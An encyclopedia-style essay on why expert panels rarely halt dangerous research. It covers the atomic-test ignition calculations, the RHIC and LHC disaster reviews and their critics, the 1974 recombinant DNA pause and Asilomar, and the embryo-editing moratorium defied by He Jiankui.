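# Expert panels on potentially lethal technologies, and why they rarely halt research

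## What expert panels do, and what counts as halting research

Expert panels on dangerous technologies are groups of specialists who judge the risks of a line of research and advise on it, usually without the power to stop it. Since the 1940s, governments, laboratories and scientists have asked such groups whether work on nuclear explosions, particle colliders, altered viruses and artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people. The research has usually continued afterwards, under guidelines or after a pause. People disagree about why it continues and about what happens when one country, company or scientist stops alone. Rivals may stop too, slow down, or take over the work.

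### Kinds of panel

Government advisory committees have the clearest rules. The United States has about 1,000 of them in any given year, according to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide to the law that governs them. One is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises every federal department with an interest in the life sciences on dual-use research, meaning research with legitimate aims whose results others could use to cause serious harm.

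Sometimes scientists call the meeting themselves. In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss recombinant DNA, which they had learned to make by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. In *On Asilomars* (Stanford Law School, 2015), the law professor Hank Greely uses "Asilomar" to mean any process in which researchers call for a stop to their own work until a meeting has sorted out the issues. He thought there were too few examples to judge whether the method works.

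A laboratory can also commission a safety study of its own machine, as CERN, the European particle physics centre, did before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. On a smaller scale, some committees review individual projects. The usual American example is the institutional biosafety committee inside a university or research institute. International scientific assessments have the broadest scope. For the International AI Safety Report, a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarises the evidence for governments and leaves policy choices to them.

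Many of the people at Asilomar ran the experiments themselves and could stop doing them, whereas members of the other panels have to persuade somebody else to stop.

### From the question to the decision

Someone outside an expert panel normally sets its question. CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 5* requires an American advisory committee to have authority from a statute or the President, or a formal finding by the head of an agency that it would serve the public interest. Whoever creates the committee also sets its remit. NSABB's remit is to advise on the oversight of dual-use research, which assumes there is research to oversee. A remit can therefore leave out the question of a halt before the members have met.

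The law requires a balance of viewpoints on a panel, but the official who wants the advice often chooses the members. At the National Biodefense Science Board, which advises the US health department, the Secretary appoints members from among the country's leading scientific, public health and medical experts, under a charter published by ASPR, the department's preparedness office. The charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it. Members of government boards can also be removed early. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed every member of the National Science Board without giving a reason, according to Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board*. That board directs research funding and does not assess dangers, so the case is relevant here only because it shows how much power the appointing official keeps. If critics of a field get no seats, there may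 be nobody on the panel to argue for stopping the research.

Much of the evidence a panel needs comes from the people under review or is restricted by secrecy rules. Steinbruner and Okutani (2004), in *The Protective Oversight of Biotechnology*, put American spending on research into dangerous biological agents at about $2.75 billion, with over a third of it subject to security classification. They also noted that nobody had systematically measured how readily the most worrying pathogens spread because of their own biology, as distinct from social conditions. Some dangers appear only after an experiment is over. Australian researchers who wanted an alternative to toxic pesticides accidentally turned mousepox, a mild pathogen, into a lethal one, and a panel that met beforehand would have had little reason to object.

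Panel members then have to weigh risk against benefit, with no common unit for the two. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone can do this. In remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people cannot agree, even in hindsight, whether cars were good on balance. If he was right, many panels will end without a clear verdict, and the research will continue as a result.

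Review procedures for single projects can favor managing risks over refusing the work. *Dual-Use Research*, a guidance page for scientists in US government laboratories, describes one such procedure. The biosafety committee and the project's lead scientist check whether the proposed work could produce any of seven kinds of worrying experimental effect. If it could, they ask whether it meets the official definition of dual-use research of concern. If it does, they write a risk management plan, and the project proceeds under that plan with continuing oversight.

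Officials make the final decision. Under the American statute reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 10*, advisory committees "should be advisory only", and the responsible officer or agency determines every matter they consider. Officials may therefore set aside even a unanimous call to stop research. Advice to take precautions can also go unheeded. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* listed among the open issues whether local institutions would implement NSABB's guidelines and whether its recommendations would apply to agencies outside the health department.

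### Pauses, bans and halts

People use "stopping research" for several different acts. A pause is a temporary stop with an end date or a condition for resuming. In January 2012, two groups that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets agreed, with colleagues, to suspend such experiments for 60 days. A moratorium is a pause that a whole field or several countries are supposed to observe. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) say a moratorium needs an exact account of what it forbids, the grounds for it, and either a fixed term or an event that ends it, so by their definition it cannot be permanent.

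A funding ban binds only those who depend on the funder. In October 2014, for example, the US government stopped paying for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties. This ban was also a pause, because it was to last only until officials understood the risks better. A legal prohibition binds everyone within a jurisdiction, at least on paper. Kaan and colleagues cite a survey of 18 countries on changes to embryo DNA that descendants would inherit. Those countries generally ban clinical use, but some of the bans have exceptions and some of the rules are too vague to guide anyone.

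Abandonment happens without an order, when scientists or companies give up a line of work because it looks useless, unprofitable or disreputable. Human reproductive cloning is close to an example, though several nations and American states also passed laws against it. Greely recalls that almost all the scientists in the field denounced it without a formal moratorium or a meeting to define the issues. A halt, whether by prohibition, loss of funding or abandonment, is meant to last, while most of what newspapers call halts are pauses.

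Halting research is also different from halting deployment. *One size fits all* recounts how Austria gave up a completed nuclear power plant after voters opposed nuclear energy in 1978, but that vote did not ban nuclear physics. In 2015 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended careful research on making the Earth reflect more sunlight, but strongly discouraged deployment. Permitting research while forbidding use gives no protection when the experiment itself is the hazard, as when people fear that a new virus will leak from the laboratory or that a particle collision will set off something irreversible.

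### The dispute over relinquishment

The main explanations for why research continues were already circulating in 2000. In April of that year Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He feared these technologies more than others because their products might copy themselves. He judged defensive shields to be either infeasible or as dangerous as what they would guard against, so he proposed relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He acknowledged that verifying compliance with an agreement would be harder for technologies in commercial hands, but he thought it was possible.

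Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but rejected his remedy. He argued that giving up broad fields would be "economic suicide" for whoever did it and would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the deadly expertise. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, such as a professional rule against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. The philosopher Max More went further in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that unilateral relinquishment means "unilateral disarmament", because reckless developers will ignore even the narrow rules, and that open societies must speed up because only the most advanced knowledge can defend them.

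The race argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that stopping alone is futile because somebody else will soon produce the same knowledge, and the second is that it does harm because that somebody will be worse. Kaan and colleagues describe a milder version, displacement, in which researchers move to countries with looser rules. Their example is embryonic stem cell research, where resources tended to gather in permissive places. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* challenges the claim of futility, citing the bird flu pause as anecdotal evidence that individual scientists can sometimes change the pace of a field. The claim of harm depends on whether particular rivals exist, how far along they are, and whether they would slow down if the leader did.

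A plainer explanation is that panels advise and do not decide. This limit has a democratic justification, since officials answer to voters and courts and a dozen specialists do not. Few people would want such a group to be able to close a field. But lack of formal power cannot be the full explanation, because scientists without it have influenced governments before. Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues (2000), in *Misuse of Science*, a draft for the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, recalled that governments lacked the knowledge to start nuclear weapons programmes by themselves, and that scientists "had to inform and prod them into action". Some further reason is needed to explain why governments would be less likely to follow advice to stop than advice to build.

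One possible reason panels rarely halt research is that their members come from the field under review. Steinbruner and Okutani found that most leading researchers in the relevant areas of biology were not thinking about destructive uses and were reluctant to acknowledge the problem, and that many were openly resistant. They wanted reviewers with no direct part in the research, including representatives of the public. Kaan and colleagues favor relying on insiders, arguing that legislators get their science second-hand and that scientists and clinicians in the field know best which approaches will work. They also want scientists who see promise in embryo editing to advocate for its benefits, which is what critics of insider panels worry about. However, the assumption that research will and should continue extends well beyond interested parties. Even Atiyah and his Pugwash colleagues, in a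 paper written to warn about weapons, declared that "we neither want nor can stop scientific research".

The remaining explanation is that a halt is seldom warranted. Against Joy, More argued that relinquishment was unethical because the deaths Joy feared were speculative, while deaths from disease and ageing were certain. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy that the threats were real but argued that renunciation might carry the greater risk over several decades. He reasoned that natural plagues and asteroid impacts also threaten catastrophe, and that the same research that creates dangers also produces vaccines and defences. He wanted transnational regulation with inspectors and sanctions. If Hughes is right, a panel that lets research continue under rules has done its job.

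All of this assumes that halts are rare. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought Joy had overlooked how often society slows technologies down. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed the industry "to a crawl". Monsanto had just suspended research on sterile seeds. Hughes, by contrast, held that complete prohibition of such dual-use technologies had never been politically feasible. The two positions are compatible, since Brown and Duguid were mostly counting slowdowns in deployment, and public opposition and markets played a larger part in their examples than any panel. They also observed that a warning can prompt the action that makes it look foolish later, which makes it harder to judge panels by whether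 disaster followed. Their own forecasting was mixed. They dismissed robots as unable to learn "in any significant way", a judgement that now looks wrong and is a reason for caution about arguing that research should continue because the danger is remote.

Different kinds of evidence help settle different parts of the dispute over why panels rarely halt research. A risk calculation can show how small a danger looked and how much the result depended on its assumptions, but a reassuring result doesn't show what the panel would have done with an alarming one. Committee minutes and case histories record the reasons members stated. Archives from both sides of a rivalry can show whether the rival was really racing, which decision-makers at the time often could not know. Formal models identify the conditions under which each actor proceeds even though all would prefer that everyone stopped, but only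 historical evidence can show whether a given rivalry met those conditions. Counts of abandoned technologies correct for the tendency to remember only what got built, but the totals depend on the definition of abandonment. Treaties provide evidence on whether rivals can stop together and check on one another. The newest evidence is the conduct of AI developers, much of it reported by the companies themselves.

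## Calculations of catastrophe: the first atomic test and particle colliders

Physicists have calculated at least three times whether a planned experiment could destroy the world. They did so before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State in 2000, and before CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008. Each time they concluded that it could not, and the experiment went ahead. These cases are simpler than most that panels face, because the physicists had to assess only the experiment itself, not what a malicious user might do with the results.

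### Igniting the atmosphere

Some of the scientists working on the bomb feared that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse too, and so on around the planet. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this in Los Alamos report LA-602. The report dates from August 1946, a year after the test, so the decision to go ahead cannot have relied on it, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

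A fusion fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from nuclear reactions, which throw out fast particles that heat nearby nuclei and, through them, electrons. The hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists therefore compared the two rates at different temperatures. When they didn't know a quantity, they chose a dangerous value. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, for instance, so for their worst case they assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction and released 17.7 million electronvolts.

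Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of only about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, which the report calls disquieting. Such temperatures would have required a bomb far larger than any then under consideration, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, light would also pick up energy from the hot electrons on its way out, cooling the air even faster. The report ends by allowing for a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and it calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

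In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been ready to call off the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in LA-602 for this famous figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the Los Alamos work, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had also rejected the figure in print, in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

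Later work supported Bethe. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a self-sustaining explosion of the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons. Teller, however, had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test, in July, had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

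### Three scenarios at Brookhaven

RHIC, at Brookhaven, collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter about the danger of black holes there, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but raised another possible disaster, involving particles called strangelets, which he considered "not plausible". The reply set off more questions in the press, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Within weeks Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review every proposed disaster. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) covers three disasters.

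To make a black hole, a collision must squeeze so much energy into so small a space that light cannot escape. The panel assumed that all the collision's energy ended up in the smallest volume it could define, and still found gravity too weak by at least 22 orders of magnitude.

The second scenario was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might shift it to a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The panel could not set a firm limit on this risk from theory alone, so it used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding in space for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated how many of these collisions had happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. An updated estimate for iron nuclei at RHIC's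 energy was about 10⁴⁷ collisions, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. After allowing for the scarcity of gold in cosmic rays, the panel put the chance of a disaster below 2 in 10²⁶.

Most of the report was about strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, four things would have to be true: such matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, a collision can produce one, and the lump has a negative charge. A negative strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing, whereas a positive one would surround itself with electrons and stop growing. The panel thought each condition unlikely but knew of nothing that would stop a dangerous strangelet once it existed.

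Cosmic rays give weaker reassurance here. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon has survived. However, a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates tends to fly on at high speed and may break up in the lunar soil. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a new particle almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in deep space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often. The three physicists put the risk below one in 50 million over RHIC's ten years.

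Busza and colleagues concluded that evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" all three disasters, and they saw no reason to delay.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's management commissioned a safety study of the LHC, published in 2003, and later an update. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) again started from cosmic rays, calculating that they had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun.

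The question of black holes now needed a longer answer because theory had changed. The Brookhaven panel had called the idea that accelerators would approach the energies at which gravity matters "a pipe dream". Soon afterwards, physicists were discussing theories with extra dimensions of space, and in some of these theories gravity becomes strong at energies the LHC might reach. Most physicists expected any resulting black hole to evaporate at once through the radiation Stephen Hawking had predicted, but no experiment had detected that radiation.

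Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered black holes that do not evaporate. Electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so billions would have accumulated there by now, with no visible effect. Neutral ones are harder to rule out, because fast ones from cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while slow ones from the LHC might stay inside it.

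The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined that case in 2008 using white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), they found that if gravity's extra dimensions matter only below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. If the extra dimensions matter at larger scales, the hole might grow quickly, but then black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

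### How small a risk is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to the claim, which both the Brookhaven panel and Dar's group made at first, that the limits from cosmic rays were reassuring enough by themselves. He did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets. Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as the limit allowed.

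| Evidence behind the limit | First limit on the risk | Revised limit | Expected deaths at the revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting lunar iron, below RHIC's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Iron hitting lunar iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold hitting lunar iron, below RHIC's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Supernova rate (Dar's group) | 1 in 50 million | unchanged | 120 |

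In the first version of its report, the panel had described the two weakest of these limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". For gold at RHIC's full energy, the case most like the experiment, the Moon's survival set no useful limit.

These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk from RHIC might be exactly zero. But an upper bound is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high, and he doubted that RHIC would have won political approval had it been certain to kill 120 people. As a standard, he used British rules on nuclear waste, which accepted at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of an event that might kill about five people. Scaled up to an event that would kill everyone alive, the limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². He conceded that the second step was controversial, and that the benefits of the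 physics might justify some risk. Brookhaven, however, had presented the risk as negligible rather than arguing that the benefits justified it.

De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply a risk limit by the global population. Kent did not treat the result as a forecast, though the objection would be fair against anyone who did. After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues withdrew the comforting descriptions and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They also admitted that an unstable strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory but decay before it reached a star, which left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They still found the theoretical arguments compelling. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had also found several loopholes in the limits, and he agreed that these loopholes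 did not affect the theoretical arguments.

By then the machine had been approved. Kent believed the government had relied partly on the original text, and he knew of no attempt to seek new approval based on the revised one. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

If the case for safety rests on theory, its strength depends on how often good theoretical arguments turn out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

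P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Of these numbers, a safety calculation provides only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the physicists made a mistake in their theory, model or arithmetic.

In a hypothetical case, a panel calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possible flaw therefore adds 1/10,000 multiplied by 1/1,000, or one in 10 million, to the almost exactly one in a billion that comes from the argument being sound. The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the panel's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. Cutting the calculated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. In a talk, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole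 disaster at the LHC. The chance that such a number is wrong is far larger than the number itself, and Johnson applies similar reasoning to the talk in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Even careful arguments can be flawed. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar's group. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. Nuclear weapons designers made a serious mistake of this kind in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

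The Brookhaven argument also had a flaw, which nobody on the panel had noticed. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can exist only on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw made little difference.

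One weakness of the formula is that nobody knows what value to give P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in the case against strangelets would not make strangelets likely. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The Brookhaven panel had at least begun to justify a low figure for its own collider, since several independent theoretical arguments would all have to fail before a disaster could happen. The formula can also seem to forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord's group replied that where there is no plausible mechanism for a disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one.

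Ord's group recommended using several independent arguments rather than one very precise one, and praised Giddings and Mangano for doing so. For the black holes to be dangerous, the theory of their decay, the argument about electric charge, and the evidence from dense stars would all have to fail. Even so, the group wanted people from several disciplines to study the question further before CERN relied on the safety report, though it expected CERN to go ahead without that study.

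### Who asked, who answered, and the courts

Brookhaven and CERN each chose the people who judged the safety of their colliders. All four members of the Brookhaven panel had research funding from the US Department of Energy, which also paid for RHIC. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 LHC report worked in CERN's theory division. For its answer on stable black holes, the report relied on work that one of them, Mangano, had done with Giddings. Committees in biology have similar conflicts of interest. It would have been hard to find physicists who understood strangelets and had no connection with the field, and publication allowed outsiders to find mistakes. CERN also gave Kent financial support while he was writing his criticism. But expertise in physics doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well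 before an experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it.

Opponents of the colliders also went to court, and lost. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, a federal court in Hawaii ruled in 2008 that the American share of the LHC was too small for US environmental review law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that the plaintiff's fear of harm was speculative and that the United States did not control CERN. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint the same year because the complainant had not coherently explained how the damage would occur. The American courts decided the case on jurisdiction and standing (the right to bring a case), so the physicists' own assessment remained the only detailed judgement of the danger.

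Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that a delay at Brookhaven could have helped its rival CERN, which gave the American laboratory a reason to want a quick answer. The wartime race with Germany explains much of the hurry to build the bomb, and it may explain why Compton would have tolerated a risk of three in a million. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The same article quotes Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalling that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction could get out of control.

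The safety reports all argued that the disaster could not happen, and none said the experiment should go ahead because somebody else would do it anyway. They recommended no halt, so nobody had to ask whether a rival would respect one. Rivalry could have influenced who sat on a panel or how quickly it reported, but it cannot explain the verdicts, because the case for safety depended on the physics.

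## Pauses called by scientists: recombinant DNA, embryo editing and mirror life

Biologists have asked colleagues to hold off on research at least three times, whereas the physicists who assessed the colliders found no danger and so had no reason to. In 1974 biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause lasted about seven months. From 2015 they opposed starting pregnancies with genetically edited embryos, but a scientist in China did so anyway. In 2024 they warned against building organisms out of mirror-image molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do. The biologists had no power to punish anyone who carried on.

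### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to find out whether a virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. He also planned to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that if SV40 could cause cancer in people, the engineered bacteria might spread it.

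Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he asked other scientists what they thought and that autumn postponed the step involving *E. coli*. He went ahead with the rest, and in 1972 his group spliced bacterial genes into SV40, making the first artificial DNA hybrid.

Berg's restraint did not hold the field back for long. By 1973 Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had a much easier method, using a single enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends. Berg said the method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning him for materials, often for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found they had not thought about the hazards. A student in his laboratory helped Boyer and Cohen copy frog genes in *E. coli* without telling him.

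That June, scientists who had heard Boyer describe the method at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes what followed. Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and he remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they and several others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types:

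- experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins
- experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or to DNA from other viruses

They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists better understood the hazards or could adequately prevent the molecules from spreading. An international meeting would discuss the question early in 1975.

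Any laboratory with the enzyme could have broken the pause. Earlier, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had worried about sharing some hybrid viruses, and NIH had agreed to send them only to researchers who signed a promise to take precautions. A number of those researchers broke the promise.

The 1974 pause seems to have held. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, gave up experiments he had already started on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and David Baltimore of MIT set aside work on polio. A French government agency applied the pause when it reviewed research grants. The pause was also easier to keep because it covered only some of the work and was due to last just a few months. Scientists had little to gain from breaking it in secret, since they get credit for a discovery by publishing it.

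### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 scientists attended the Asilomar meeting of 24–27 February 1975, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg made the final decisions on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists had too little evidence to judge the hazards, and they had deferred the experiments most likely to provide it. A pause that lasted until the risk was known could have gone on indefinitely. But the 1974 letter also allowed work to resume if containment improved. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a group of virus specialists designed one overnight. The organisers then sorted experiments into four tiers of risk, with stricter laboratory precautions for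 each higher tier, which allowed work to resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

Agreement on details was harder. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the panel that had drafted rules for bacteria how many of its members had handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause lifted without the restrictions the panel proposed. On the virus panel, Lewis alone refused to sign a report that would have let most experiments resume under existing cancer-virus rules. He wanted safer carriers for the DNA first. A day later the panel issued a revised report that endorsed using weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

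On the third evening, lawyers told the audience about negligence suits and workers' compensation. One suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' research. Fredrickson thought this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning, most of them supported Brenner's motion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen. Anderson voted for it because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The following day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

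### Responsible self-government, or a narrow agenda?

Admirers of Asilomar credit scientists with interrupting promising work before anyone had been hurt. Harold Green, a lawyer who spoke on the first day, called the pause a moral precedent. The rules were a burden because they pushed many experiments into scarce high-containment laboratories. These rules stayed largely intact until the end of 1978, and parts of them were still in force when Fredrickson wrote. As NIH director he had been responsible for the permanent guidelines, so he was hardly a neutral judge. But he refused to count the absence of later accidents in Asilomar's favor, because nobody in 1975 could have known how things would turn out.

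Critics object to who took part and what they discussed. The historian Sheldon Krimsky faulted the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion, the treatment of dissent and the lack of public involvement. He suggested that health and environmental organisations could have nominated participants, though he admitted the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. According to a critique republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the scientists concentrated on means and neglected ends. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, although Distillations reports that fears of biological warfare came up in conversation. Mertz had worried from the start that the work might lead to eugenics.

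Biologists in Science for the People, an activist group, sent the meeting an open letter asking that the pause continue until the public had a part in the decision. They doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely by themselves. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers attending, made a similar point: "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments."

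In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. After more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended rules close to those NIH had just issued, and the city made them law. Scientists' self-interest therefore does not fully explain why the research resumed, since people with no career in the field also allowed it. But the board started with rules that specialists had written, and it had less occasion to consider what the MIT biologist Ethan Signer called the real issue, "whether we should do this stuff in the first place".

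The public argument left some scientists sorry that they had spoken up. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response". When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he had regrets, he said he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. Scientists who expect a warning to bring years of hearings have a reason to keep quiet.

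### Heritable embryo editing

Embryo editing shows what happens to a pause when one scientist defies it. A mistake could harm a child and that child's descendants, but would not kill millions of people. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made changes to embryo DNA cheap and fairly easy. In March of that year, Berg, Baltimore and others published a call in *Science* to hold off clinical use while experts and the public discussed it. Greely wrote in his post for Stanford Law School that this might become another Asilomar.

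That December, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue. The organisers set no end date and did not say how to judge whether society had agreed.

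In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5* to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but did not make them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

Human cloning had also attracted people willing to defy the scientific consensus. Greely recalls that two fertility doctors, Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori, and Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, all said they had tried it, but he saw no good reason to believe that any had succeeded. They worked outside mainstream science with a very difficult technique. He Jiankui, by contrast, had a university post and a technique that many laboratories could use, so other scientists' disapproval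 was not much of an obstacle.

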